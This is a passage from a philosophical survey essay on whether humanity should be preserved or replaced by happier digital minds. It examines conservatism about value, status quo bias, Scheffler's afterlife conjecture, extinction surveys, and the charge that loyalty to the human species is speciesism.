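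A person might also prefer the second history simply because it improves over time, while the first gets worse. A better test could compare a history in which one statue stands forever with one in which an equally good statue replaces it halfway through. Neither history improves, so a preference for the single lasting statue would be better evidence for conservatism. But some people might prefer the history with two statues for its variety, and it is not obvious that intuitions about endless histories are reliable.

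### Is replacement bad once, or for as long as the original would have lasted?

A conservative who thinks replacement is bad should be able to say at what time it is bad. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* presents this as a dilemma. If the loss counts only once, at the moment of replacement, a large enough gain will justify replacing the original. The post supposes that replacing a child destroys 1,000 units of value and that the new child would be happier by 1,500. The parents should then replace their child, which is the sort of thing conservatism was supposed to forbid.

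A reader commenting on the post argues that conservatives should be moderates. The reader says they object to replacing something valuable for a marginal improvement, but have never ruled out replacing it for a larger one. This fairly describes Cohen's position, and most people's horror at exchanging a child has sources other than this conservatism, including the child's own claim to go on living.

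But a loss that counts only once gives little protection against replacement when the future is long. If a replacement destroys 1,000 units of value but makes every later century better by one unit, the gains match the loss after 1,000 centuries. If the civilisation lasted another million years, the gains would be ten times the loss.

The alternative is to count the loss for as long as the original would have lasted. Replacing something that would have lasted forever is then worthwhile only if the gain in each century exceeds the loss in each century. The post's objection is a series of replacements. In one world, a single, barely happy person lives forever. In another, a slightly happier person takes their place after a hundred years, a still happier one follows a century later, and so on. If each improvement is smaller than the lasting loss, the conservative must say that every replacement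 makes things worse. The conservative must then rank the second world below the first, even after enough replacements have made its people blissful.

Another comment points out that an immortal's life contains an enormous amount of happiness, and that many people would prefer a world without death. Statues illustrate the objection without these complications. Suppose a town replaces its statue every century. Each replacement adds 1 unit of value per century but also causes a lasting loss of 2. After 1,000 replacements, the town has a masterpiece worth 1,000 units more per century than the mediocre statue it started with. The conservative subtracts 2,000 for the missing statues and judges the result disastrous.

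The sum looks wrong partly because only one of those statues could ever have stood in the square. A conservative might therefore subtract only 2 units, however many replacements there have been, and approve of the series once it includes three of them. But then destroying the second or third statue would count as no further loss, and a conservative should care about those statues too.

A loss might also fade. If it is worth 100 units in the first century and half as much each century after that, the total never exceeds 200, and a gain of 1 unit a century makes up for it within 20,000 years. Over a long future, a fading loss is therefore no stronger a reason against replacement than a loss that counts once. Someone who wants conservatism to resist replacement over that long a period probably has to accept lasting losses, along with an implausible judgment about the town. That may be tolerable,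 since the replacement of humanity could be a single event rather than the first of a thousand.

### Status quo bias

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected so strongly that the company brought the original back. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this episode to introduce status quo bias, a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. Experimenters have measured this bias by giving two groups the same options and telling only one group which option is the status quo. People are significantly more likely to choose an option when it is presented as the status quo, whether they are choosing investments, health plans or the colour of a car.

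If people have this tendency, they would probably find Cohen's examples persuasive even if his theory were false. *Against Conservatism About Value* makes this its other main objection. The objection is serious because psychologists have documented the bias independently, whereas critics who explain away a moral intuition often rely on a speculative story about its origins.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect the bias. When someone opposes a change in some quantity, such as an increase in the human lifespan, we can ask whether they would also oppose a change in the opposite direction. If they would, they are claiming that the present level is better than those on either side of it. It would be surprising if the actual level just happened to be the best of a wide range of possible levels, so they owe an explanation. Bostrom and Ord allow that people can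 often supply one. For instance, the United States might be better off with the metric system but reasonably decline to switch because of the expense.

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for quantities that can go up or down, which doesn't cover exchanging one statue for another. A critic can adapt it by supposing that the better statue already stands in the square and asking whether the town should replace it with the lesser one. Cohen would keep whichever statue was there. The critic sees a preference that flips with the status quo as a sign of bias, while Cohen thinks loyalty to existing things consists of having such preferences.

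Nebel replies that conservatism can supply the explanation the test requires. A change in either direction might damage an existing thing of value, such as a way of life, and that would be a reason to oppose both. He calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change may still outweigh that reason. He also rejects Cohen's argument that his own conservatism is exempt because Bostrom and Ord restricted the test to beliefs about consequences. Nebel answers that if people have reason to preserve valuable things, an outcome in which they do so may be better in that respect, so conservatism does have implications about consequences.

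Nebel does not defend every preference for the status quo. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any disruption, by reversing the signs and changing every driver's habits overnight. Many people would say that Britain has no reason to keep driving on the left, and a conservative can agree, since the switch would destroy nothing valuable. Nebel contrasts this with the biblical story of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, along with twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to regret the deaths of his first children.

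Someone who failed the reversal test would still need to justify their preference, but their failure would not show that conservatism is false. Nebel's reply shows that some of these preferences are rational *if* conservatism is true, but it can't show that conservatism is true. A conservative who appeals to the statue as evidence for it will again be accused of bias.

Some cases can help distinguish status quo bias from conservatism because the two predict different reactions. Someone with simple status quo bias should want to refuse the genie's offer, while a conservative can accept it. If people accept but still regret the loss of the statue, a preference for the familiar doesn't fully explain their regret. Mirrored Histories is another test, because neither history is the status quo. A preference for the history without the destruction would be some evidence for conservatism, although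 it could also come from the related habit of weighing losses more heavily than equal gains.

Some defences of conservatism rely less on intuitions about replacement. Nebel's object-affecting argument uses a claim about existence that philosophers accept for independent reasons. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it, and claims that this avoids status quo bias rather than trying to justify it. Both arguments still have to persuade people who feel no regret when a good thing is replaced by a better one.

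### Attachment

Quigley thinks philosophers should explain people's ordinary loyalty to what they have before looking for a special kind of value in existing things. On his account, people become attached to things through familiarity. Someone who has driven a car for years, or rebuilt its engine, becomes sensitive to its qualities and comes to rely on its place in her life. Losing it would hurt her, which gives her and others a reason to favour it over a car nobody is attached to.

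The account explains Cohen's attachment to his eraser as easily as his attachment to his college, because people become attached to things of no great value. It also naturally explains why people want to restore what they have lost. They stay attached to a thing for a while after it is gone, so the wish to rebuild a demolished house is strong at first and weakens as they settle into the new one. In rare cases, someone can be attached to a thing that has never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream home, it seems better to build her that house than a very different one that is slightly better.

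This explains why people are conservative without showing that they should be. Quigley finds the justification in Cohen's remarks about accepting the given. Someone who is always ready to trade her home or her husband for a better one is unlikely to be content, even if most of the trades go well. To be content, people must often refrain from comparing what they have with the alternatives. But someone who never made such comparisons would stay in a terrible job or defend an unjust law because she was used to it. Quigley counts the pain of losing even a bad arrangement as a real harm, though one that justice may require people to bear.

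Nebel's examples of unvalued ecosystems and distant planets don't fit this account. Quigley replies that these examples are remote from the everyday disposition Cohen set out to explain, and that respect for the status-value of planets can hardly be widespread among people who happily eat factory-farmed pigs. That seems a good answer if the aim is to describe people's attitudes, but it is weaker against the view that people ought to care more about both pigs and planets.

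Quigley concludes that conservatism and maximising value don't conflict. Attachments have value and breaking them does harm, and a utilitarian can count both. Because a utilitarian can accept nearly all of Quigley's account, it is the easiest version of conservatism to believe, but also the least useful for opposing replacement. Billions of people are attached to human life as it is, and losing it would hurt them badly. But the happiness of enough digital minds could outweigh that pain, and a slow enough transition might cause very little of it. In the dwindling case, the account has the same weakness as the appeal to people's wishes, because the last generation may no longer be attached to the idea of human descendants. Cohen and Nebel can say that something worth keeping would still be lost, whether or not anyone minded.

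## Whether humanity is itself worth keeping

All Souls College has replaced all its members many times and is still the same college, so someone can want to keep it without having any particular fellow in mind. Finneron-Burns thinks most people, when pressed, see humanity similarly, almost as a corporate entity independent of the people who make it up. If so, and if humanity is also valuable for its own sake, Cohen's bias in favour of existing valuable things should extend to humanity.

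### Sustaining humanity without multiplying people

Frick holds that humanity has final value, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do. On this argument, as *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) explains, anyone who responds appropriately to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival. Other considerations can defeat that disposition. Frick thinks the reason to keep humanity going would presumably lose its force if future lives were not worth living, and he wants a flourishing humanity, not one that "grimly soldiers on".

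Valuing humanity for its own sake doesn't require wanting as many people as possible. Someone who treasures the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it, but need not want everyone on Earth to learn it. By contrast, if humanity is worth preserving because happy lives add value, doubling a happy population does as much good as saving one of the same size from disappearing.

Frick's account therefore suits people who agree with Narveson that creating happy people is morally neutral. Frick also discusses an objection to that idea from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a policy harms existing people and also leads to some extra happy people. If adding those people makes the new outcome incomparable with the old one, we can no longer say that the policy makes things worse, even though it harms people and benefits nobody. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". If his objection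 succeeds, new happy lives may add value after all, which would restore the case for creating happy digital minds.

A successionist could also grant that humanity has final value but reply that a digital civilisation would have it too, and perhaps more of it. Frick needs something like Cohen's conservatism to favour humanity over a successor that doesn't yet exist. Mogensen groups Frick and Cohen together as philosophers who think people should conserve humanity as an existing thing of value.

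### A world without children

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from what people care about. By the afterlife he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He first imagines a person who will live to a normal age but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. He thinks few people in her position would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it. He also doubts that many would weigh the joys the collision would end against the torture it would prevent before deciding how to feel.

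Much of the horror here comes from the violent deaths of people she loves. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Everyone can still live out a normal life, but Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would sink into apathy and despair, as James's does. Her characters lose interest even in sex, and the government opens "national porn shops" to revive it. At the core of this prediction is what he calls the afterlife conjecture, that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities and see less reason to pursue them.

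Some activities would plainly matter less if humanity had no future. A cancer researcher works towards a cure that may be decades away and would mostly benefit later patients. Novelists and historians often write with a future audience in mind. People who keep up a tradition, or work for the good of their nation, want it to outlast them. More speculatively, Scheffler suggests that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might lose some of its point, because people may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations.

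It is unsurprising that people give up on goals they can't reach, but Scheffler is struck that the researcher works cheerfully even though she expects to die before anyone finds the cure. The prospect of her own death doesn't undermine her work the way the absence of later people would. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He considers whether the despair might come only from disappointed expectations, since James's characters grew up believing that humanity would continue. But he finds it hard to believe that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident that their activities were worthwhile.

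Scheffler traces these reactions partly to attachment and partly to a conservatism like Cohen's. He sees something close to a conceptual link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Because people die, they depend on others to look after what they value, and they take part in traditions for that purpose. He also thinks people want a personal connection to the future, so that it seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

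The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Scheffler relies on a novel and his own sense of how people would react, and he says he is speculating. The conjecture is also about what people care about, which may differ from what is worth caring about. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler adds in a later book that the value of humanity itself gives people reasons to extend the chain of generations, and that these reasons don't depend on attachment.

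### Would digital successors be enough?

Neither of Scheffler's disasters leaves any people or successors. But in the dwindling case, digital minds remain and might finish the physics, perform the music and read the novels. Whether this would satisfy the people who depend on successors varies with the project.

If digital minds replaced humanity, cancer research would lose much of its value. Digital minds don't get cancer, and a cure found after the last human died would be too late for the patients it was meant to help. Mathematics would lose almost nothing, since digital mathematicians can build on proofs as well as humans can. A novel written for posterity would lose some of its value, because digital readers might understand a book about growing old, but it would no longer be about them. Midwifery would probably end, while digital minds could continue to play chess and study Sanskrit.

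In a paper that Fanciullo discusses, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that human extinction would wrong past people who made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species. Digital minds might benefit from those sacrifices, but someone who died so that her descendants could be free was probably not thinking of digital minds.

People's personal connection to the future seems to depend more on shared values than on biology. Scheffler says people take comfort in thinking that, if they could come back, they would still be socially at home. A peasant from 1500 might feel less at home in a modern city than we would among digital minds raised on our books and jokes. AI successors could therefore provide this comfort for a while, although they might drift from human ways much faster than human societies do.

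The conjecture also challenges Shiller's view that the last people need not despair if they have company, since the characters in James's novel have company and despair anyway. Whether the last humans in the dwindling case would also despair depends on how far they saw the digital minds as their heirs. People who had freely chosen to leave the world to them presumably would see them that way. Even if they did despair, that would not show that humanity itself had value, and a successionist could weigh one generation's despair against the happiness of all the later ones.

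### Hoping for survival without being conservative

Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, agrees that people have reason to hope humanity outlives them. But he argues that someone could share this hope even if they cared only about experiences, judged everything by its consequences, had no wish to preserve things as such, and wanted no personal connection to the future.

Such a person could be distressed at what the last generation would go through. If people could stop a population collapse, she would ask how good the resulting lives would be, and Cholbi thinks any reasonable person would ask the same. She could want a tradition to continue only because that would produce more of whatever makes it good. Cholbi also denies that valuing something always involves wanting to preserve it, since someone can value childhood without wanting to remain a child.

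On the personal connection, Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's distinction between people who see their lives as stories and people who have little sense of a self that lasts through time. He finds the first group's hope "strangely egoistic", because they want future people to exist partly to finish the stories of their own lives. The second group have no story for later generations to finish, but they can still think a longer human future makes the world better.

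The charge of egoism is only partly fair, because Scheffler says that humanity's survival also matters to people in its own right. Cholbi's explanation of the distress also fits extinction by asteroid better than extinction by infertility. He suggests that we pity the last generation because death will deprive them of good experiences. But in James's infertile world, the last generation lives as long as anyone else, so something other than lost years must be upsetting them.

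His main point survives these objections, and it matters for replacement. Conservatives and consequentialists can both dread an empty world, so their dread isn't evidence for either view of value. They disagree about a world where happier digital minds replace humanity, because the consequentialist would have nothing to regret overall. Scheffler's scenarios contain no successors, so they can't help us decide between the two views.

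### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how ordinary people judge extinction. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called it bad. In the main experiment, adapted from a comparison by Parfit, 1,251 British participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter were counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

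Different participants read different versions. One replaced the humans with zebras, and in another, people became unable to have children instead of being killed. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future after a disaster but not after extinction. In a utopian version, a surviving humanity would live for a very long time in a much happier world without war or crime. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

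| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the standard version were statistically significant except the American result for sterilisation, which fell just short of significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and tend to neglect what comes later.

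The figure in the first row could be low even if people value humanity, since someone can think humanity's end a terrible loss and still judge the deaths of over six billion people a greater one. The zebra result offers some support for the idea that a species has value beyond its members, which people may overlook when thinking about billions of human deaths. But the result could also mean that people care little about individual zebras.

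Sterilisation is the closest of these versions to Scheffler's infertile world. Fewer than half of respondents in either country found the step from 80 to 100 per cent the larger one. If the end of humanity would make most activities seem pointless, one might expect nearly everyone to do so, although survey answers are weak evidence of how people would react to living in such a world.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found a similar general attitude in newer surveys. In the United States and China, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants considered it bad even if it involved no suffering. But when Americans ranked eight priorities for society, preventing extinction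 came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transport.

In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the loss of all human progress was among the most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad. Digital successors could preserve much of that progress. Participants who read the utopian version were also told that extinction would permanently erase all human knowledge and culture. Their answers are therefore poor evidence about replacement. A better test would keep the sterilisation story but vary what comes afterwards. Some participants would read about an empty planet, and others about happy digital minds carrying on human culture.

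Even a perfect survey couldn't establish that humanity has final value, because a majority can be wrong about what is valuable. Surveys can test claims about what people care about, such as Scheffler's, and show how much a judgment depends on how the case is described. Among the British participants, the share who found extinction uniquely bad more than tripled between the standard and utopian versions. This is a problem for anyone who treats the special badness of extinction as evidence of humanity's own value, because the judgment seems to depend heavily on how good the future would be, and a future of digital minds could be very good.

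### The conflict with welfare

Fanciullo prefers the view that the value of humanity's future is just the total goodness of the lives in it. He argues that philosophers who add a further value, including Frick and Scheffler, can't plausibly say how to weigh it against welfare.

Fanciullo expects these philosophers to agree that extinction would be better if every future life fell just short of being worth living, with no hope of improvement. If every life were barely worth living, they would want humanity to continue. If the lives in this good future were then made bad one at a time, continuing would at some point stop being better than extinction. For someone who counts only welfare, that point comes when the bad lives balance the good ones.

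Fanciullo says that if Frick and Scheffler choose almost exactly the same point, humanity's special value must be tiny, since it only breaks a tie. If they choose a later point, they need to say where it is. With a million lives, each worth either plus or minus 1, and a value of 1,000 units for humanity itself, extinction becomes better once more than 500,500 of the lives are bad. If humanity's own value is 10,000 units, the threshold is 505,000. Nothing we know about humanity seems to favour one number over the other.

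They could say instead that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But at some point the futures become definitely worse than extinction, and Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary too. He concedes that he hasn't shown such views to be false, because there may be a correct weight that nobody can identify. But he thinks the difficulty should still make people suspicious of them, especially when a simpler view is available.

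A defender of humanity can reply that the same difficulty is hidden in the simpler view. To call a life barely worth living, we must have weighed its pains against its pleasures and perhaps its friendships. We could imagine adding headaches to that life one at a time and ask exactly when it stops being worth living. People can't say how many headaches a friendship makes up for, but few conclude from this that friendship is worthless.

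Fanciullo's point about ties also depends on comparing humanity with an empty world. Suppose humanity has a special value only while human lives are good on the whole, and this value shrinks gradually to nothing as they get worse. It would never change whether humanity is better than an empty world, because whenever it was present, survival would already be better on welfare alone. But it could still be large enough to outweigh a difference in welfare between humans and their digital replacements. If humans would have 100 units of welfare and the replacements 150, a special value of 80 would make the human future better.

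This answer leaves humanity's value on the same scale as welfare, so a thousandfold gain, as in Hong's example, would outweigh it. The strongest reply combines Frick's claim with Narveson's. Together, they imply that the happiness of possible minds can't outweigh humanity's value in the dwindling case, so even a modest value is enough. People would still have reason not to create miserable lives, so the defender can agree with Fanciullo that a wretched future would be worse than extinction.

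This reply inherits the difficulties of Narveson's neutrality, including Broome's objection and the non-identity problem, and it too weakens once digital minds exist.

### How many humans?

Shiller considers whether humanity should be preserved because it adds to the world's diversity, as gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales do. He agrees that a planet full of identical artificial creatures would lack something valuable, however happy they were. But he argues that designers could produce far more variety with the same resources, since human beings mostly share one kind of body and similar goals. If only natural diversity counts, he notes, humans have damaged it enormously, and an artificial population might leave more of the Earth to nature. He also thinks it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. Valuing disabled people's place in a population, for instance,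 doesn't make it permissible to cause disabilities.

The reply about variety works against someone who values humanity only for what it adds to a total, but not against Frick or Cohen. If an engineer offered to create ten new species in exchange for the blue whale, diversity might increase, but people who love whales would still refuse. The point about fairness also seems weak here. The human lives would be good ones, and it is hard to see how a child with a good life has a complaint because a happier digital mind could have existed instead.

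Shiller's suggestion that a token population would be enough is harder to answer, especially on Frick's account, which includes no duty to increase the number of people and so gives no obvious reason to have eight billion of them. About a billion people were alive in 1800, and hardly anyone would say that humanity then had an eighth of its present value. If the value lies in the species, a few thousand people might be enough to preserve it.

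By contrast, the value of individuals gives each person a separate claim to protection. If a ferry is sinking with 500 people aboard, the rescuers can't stop after saving a dozen, because each of the others has a claim to rescue. Likewise, every person now alive has a claim not to lose her home or livelihood to digital minds, and that claim is no weaker if other humans are safe. But people who never exist have no such claims. If humanity shrinks gradually because people choose to have fewer children, that violates nobody's claim, and the argument for a larger population has to rest on the value of the species or its way of life.

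Frick's condition that humanity should flourish helps here. A few small communities could be healthy and content, but they couldn't keep up thousands of languages, several large religions, opera and particle physics all at once. Scheffler says people want their nations and traditions to outlast them, and most of these would disappear. If the value of present humanity includes this range of ways of life, preserving it must take many millions of people, enough to keep most of those ways of life going.

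Small communities are also fragile. An epidemic could wipe them out. The digital minds that controlled everything around them might protect them from that, but the communities could also die out if those minds stopped wanting to preserve them. Anyone who wants to ensure humanity's survival should therefore want a population large and independent enough to recover from disasters.

These considerations justify much more than Shiller's token communities, but they don't justify keeping everything for humans. Each extra million people adds less to a culture, or to its security, than the million before. A successionist can also question whether the culture needs so many humans, since digital minds could sing in operas and run physics laboratories alongside a few humans. Anyone who defends a larger human population for the sake of culture has to hold that it matters for humans to do these things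 themselves.

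## Loyalty to one's own species and the charge of speciesism

Someone might want humans to keep singing operas and running laboratories simply because she is human too. She need not believe that humanity has value that a neutral judge would recognise, so a successionist can't answer her by showing that digital minds would have more of whatever makes humanity valuable. The obvious objection is that she is prejudiced.

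### Important to us

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends an attitude like hers in *The Human Prejudice*. People once believed that humans had a definite importance in the universe, either as the finest of God's creatures or, as Luther thought, because their fallen state was God's central concern. Williams thinks this belief is an illusion, because the universe has no point of view. Bertrand Russell seemed to feel that humans are insignificant because the Earth is tiny, and Williams thinks this is equally confused, since there is no cosmic standard for humans to fall short of.

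People who favour humans may therefore mean only that humans matter more to them, not that humans matter more in any absolute sense. Rescuers set out for a burning building because they hear that there are human beings inside, without asking how rational or self-aware those people are.

Williams argues mainly against the utilitarian Peter Singer, who thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because of mental powers such as self-awareness and autonomy. Singer thinks we should look for these powers in each individual and ignore species. Williams asks why these powers should matter morally if being human doesn't. People do prize self-awareness, but much of their moral thinking also treats human beings as a distinct group. And if someone says the world is better for containing self-aware creatures, Williams thinks they have brought back the cosmic ranking.

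Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters, and that self-aware beings can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians often explain this with an imaginary observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams replies that anyone who really took in all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it an unendurable nightmare and would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that humans need limited sympathy to stay sane. However, a utilitarian can count suffering without feeling it, just as a health minister can distribute vaccines fairly without grieving for every patient. An observer who also took in all the world's joy might be less eager to destroy the planet.

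A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, makes a simpler objection. If humans can only judge from a human point of view, then people who say that humans deserve no priority are judging from it too. That seems right. Williams shows that someone can favour humans without believing in a cosmic ranking, but Singer doesn't need that belief to reject the favouritism.

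In Vox, Sigal Samuel makes a claim similar to Williams's. She objects to people who would accept humanity's end if a more valuable species could take over, because value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to Faggella, who urged his audience to ask "cosmic questions" instead of tying their morality to 23 chromosomes, and to Verdon's faith in the direction of the universe. It is less effective against Shiller, because the better lives he describes would be good for the digital minds living them. Samuel could reply that nothing is valuable to minds that don't exist yet, but that reply would rely on something like Narveson's view about creating happy people, and it would apply equally to human children who don't exist yet.

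### The benevolent aliens

Williams illustrates what loyalty to a species involves by imagining aliens who are reasonable, kind and moderately good-looking. They have far more experience than humans of running peaceful societies and have learned that too much species pride or cultural independence makes a society unstable. So they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and as many cultural peculiarities as necessary.

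Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, probably including the utilitarians, and resisters, who organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity" and appeal to loyalty to their species. He thinks people already use this ethical idea constantly but never need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can reply with a loyalty of its own.

The collaborators may appeal to principles that any rational being could accept. Williams allows that such principles may exist, though they might require only that the two species sign a non-aggression pact and live apart. If the species have to live together, the principles may well support the aliens' programme. Williams supposes that the aliens, who know human history well, conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator reluctant to agree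 would have to wonder whether her reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

Shiller would presumably not regard this as a refutation, since he thinks humanity should have the grace to step aside. The case is more worrying for people who want to be impartial but assume that impartiality could never lead to that conclusion. But Williams moves too quickly to the question of which side to take. A collaborator could join the resisters without any special loyalty to humans if she held, as a principle for all rational beings, that nobody may remove people who want to go on living.

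The aliens also already exist, so resisting them frustrates their plans and can leave them worse off, whereas declining to build digital successors frustrates only the people who wanted to build them.

### Replacing one's family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery compares loyalty to humanity with love for one's family. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory of moral value that required biological humans. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She would not have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She objects less to someone who builds a worthy successor because they think human extinction is nearly inevitable.

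Panickssery doesn't expect others to share all her preferences. It would be odd to tell a neighbour to prefer her family to his own. But they can agree that each may put their own family first, and since they belong to the same species, they can also both want their species to continue.

Killing or sterilising a stranger against their will would be wrong too, so her example doesn't isolate the preference for family. Suppose instead that a couple can either have a child or spend the same money raising a digital child who would be happier. Most people would probably say that the couple may have the human child without proving that it will have the better life. This choice is much closer to the one in the dwindling case, where the comparison with family still has some force.

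Panickssery says biology has hardwired her preference, but this doesn't justify it. One reader answered that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. The preference may also come partly from upbringing. In a paper on speciesism, Jaquet cites research by Wilks and colleagues which found that children prioritise humans over animals less than adults do.

### The parallel with racism

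According to *Science and Speciesism*, Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s and Singer popularised it. Singer defines it as prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He and other critics of speciesism rely on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. A mouse has no interest in a university education, so the principle doesn't entitle it to one. But the digital minds in the replacement debate could have every interest that humans have.

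Vox recounts that in 2015 Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for disagreeing that digital minds should take over. Successionists say much the same of people who count an AI takeover as the loss of nearly all future value. The accusation alone doesn't prove anything, but there is a serious argument for it.

Suppose a country's leaders can influence who will live there in a hundred years. They admit that people of another race would have better lives there, but adopt policies to ensure that the residents will be of their own race. They explain that they don't consider their race superior, only more important to them, and that the others will lose nothing because they will never exist. Hardly anyone would accept this explanation, but someone who wants humans rather than happier digital minds to inherit the Earth seems to be giving the same one.

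Shiller says it is understandable for creatures attached to their own existence to resist his conclusion, but that such attachments are known to produce biases in favour of one's own sex, subculture, race or species. He thinks attachment to the human species explains both people's neglect of other animals and their horror at replacement. This bias differs from status quo bias, since people could favour their own kind even when doing so required a great deal of change. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that anyone who gives one kind of being more moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them, and that if they can't, others may suspect them of bias.

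Williams replies that preferring humans differs in structure from racism and sexism. He thinks few racists ever took "he's black" to be a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or moral character that were false and helped to keep them in power. People openly give "it's a human being" as a reason, without needing any such claims to support it. He adds that other animals can't ask for a justification, so the only question humans face about them is how to treat them, whereas a white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced.

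An essay from the Prindle Institute similarly distinguishes speciesism that rests on factual claims from a "categorical" kind that doesn't. But it considers a racist who makes no factual claims and simply holds that skin colour matters morally. Such a racist may be rare, but his position has the same structure as the one Williams defends, so that structure alone can't make favouring humans acceptable. Digital minds could also ask for a justification, so a defence that relies on animals being unable to ask for one wouldn't apply to them.

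In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against Savulescu, who complains that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams relies on internalism, a disputed theory about reasons. Under internalism, a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about or would come to care about by thinking clearly. The theory might excuse a person who could never come to care about digital minds, but it would equally excuse a racist who could never come to care about other races. Loyalty to humanity therefore needs a defence that would not also excuse racism.

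A better defence is to judge loyalty to a group by how it leads people to treat outsiders. A group can want to continue without claiming that outsiders have fewer rights. For example, an island people of a few hundred might pay for childcare and language lessons so that their community will continue. Few would call them racist for wanting descendants who resemble them and speak their language, even if others might live more happily on the island. Opinion would change if the islanders let shipwrecked sailors drown to keep the island for themselves.

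Williams notes that many people support this kind of loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones, but he doesn't try to explain why. The reason is probably that loyalty helps a weak group survive but usually helps a powerful one keep others subordinate. Humans currently hold all the power over any digital minds that might exist. If humans became a small minority among far more capable minds, they would be in the islanders' position, and their loyalty would be easier to defend.

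Family loyalty has limits. A mother may pay for her son's piano lessons even when the money would do more good for a stranger's child, but she may not steal that child's medicine. If she is a judge, she may not preside at her son's trial. By the same standard, people may decline to build AI successors, but loyalty doesn't entitle them to mistreat digital minds that already exist. The Daily Princetonian's *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) describes what loyalty without limits might look like. The invaders in the film *Independence Day* appear to live in peace and unity aboard their mother ship while plundering other planets.

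### Is a species like a family?

Parents usually have special duties to their children because they chose to have them, raised them or made them dependent. Adoptive parents have these duties too, so a biological tie isn't necessary. But almost all human beings are strangers to each other, and a person has done nothing to create a special bond with someone on another continent.

We can test whether relationships or species matter more by separating them. Suppose a woman has worked for thirty years beside a digital colleague who sat with her when her husband was dying. Suppose also that a distant planet is home to humans whose ancestors lost contact with Earth 100,000 years ago. If loyalty comes from relationships, she owes more to the colleague than to those humans. Many people would agree, and for them the comparison with family will sometimes favour digital minds over humans.

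Williams's example of a burning building suggests that people help human strangers without needing a relationship with them. But each person inside has a claim to rescue that does not depend on belonging to the rescuers' species, and the rescuers would presumably also try to save an alien visitor who was calling for help. The teaching notes on Williams add that the rescuers might not make the same effort for someone in a permanent vegetative state. If so, the characteristics of individuals matter.

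Shared history is a more promising basis for loyalty to humanity than kinship. People often feel they owe something to compatriots they will never meet, because they maintain the same institutions and have inherited the same past. Humanity also has a common past, though a less unified one, and its members depend on each other for trade, medicine and a stable climate. But digital minds raised on human books would inherit much of that history. A human child conceived in 500 years would have to learn it too, and a digital child could learn it equally well. Loyalty based on shared history would therefore favour heirs raised in human culture, whether or not they were biological.

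Human beings also share a form of life. They begin as helpless infants, grow up, fall in love, get tired, and watch their parents age. A person living now would share this with a human born thousands of years later, however foreign their customs, but a digital mind might have none of it. The similarity makes it understandable that people would feel closer to human descendants. But it seems too weak to create a strict duty, since parents don't owe more to the child who resembles them most.

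### When loyalty conflicts with impartial duty

Loyalty may also require more than people should give. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning that they depend on people's relationships to the generations that would follow. Like Scheffler, he thinks people's projects go better if later generations continue them, so the final generation suffers a serious loss. Some generation must be the last, since the universe won't support life forever, but any generation facing this loss can pass it on by having children. Because of the non-identity problem, those children can't complain that their parents should have stopped, at least if their lives are good. These partial reasons therefore always favour prolonging the species.

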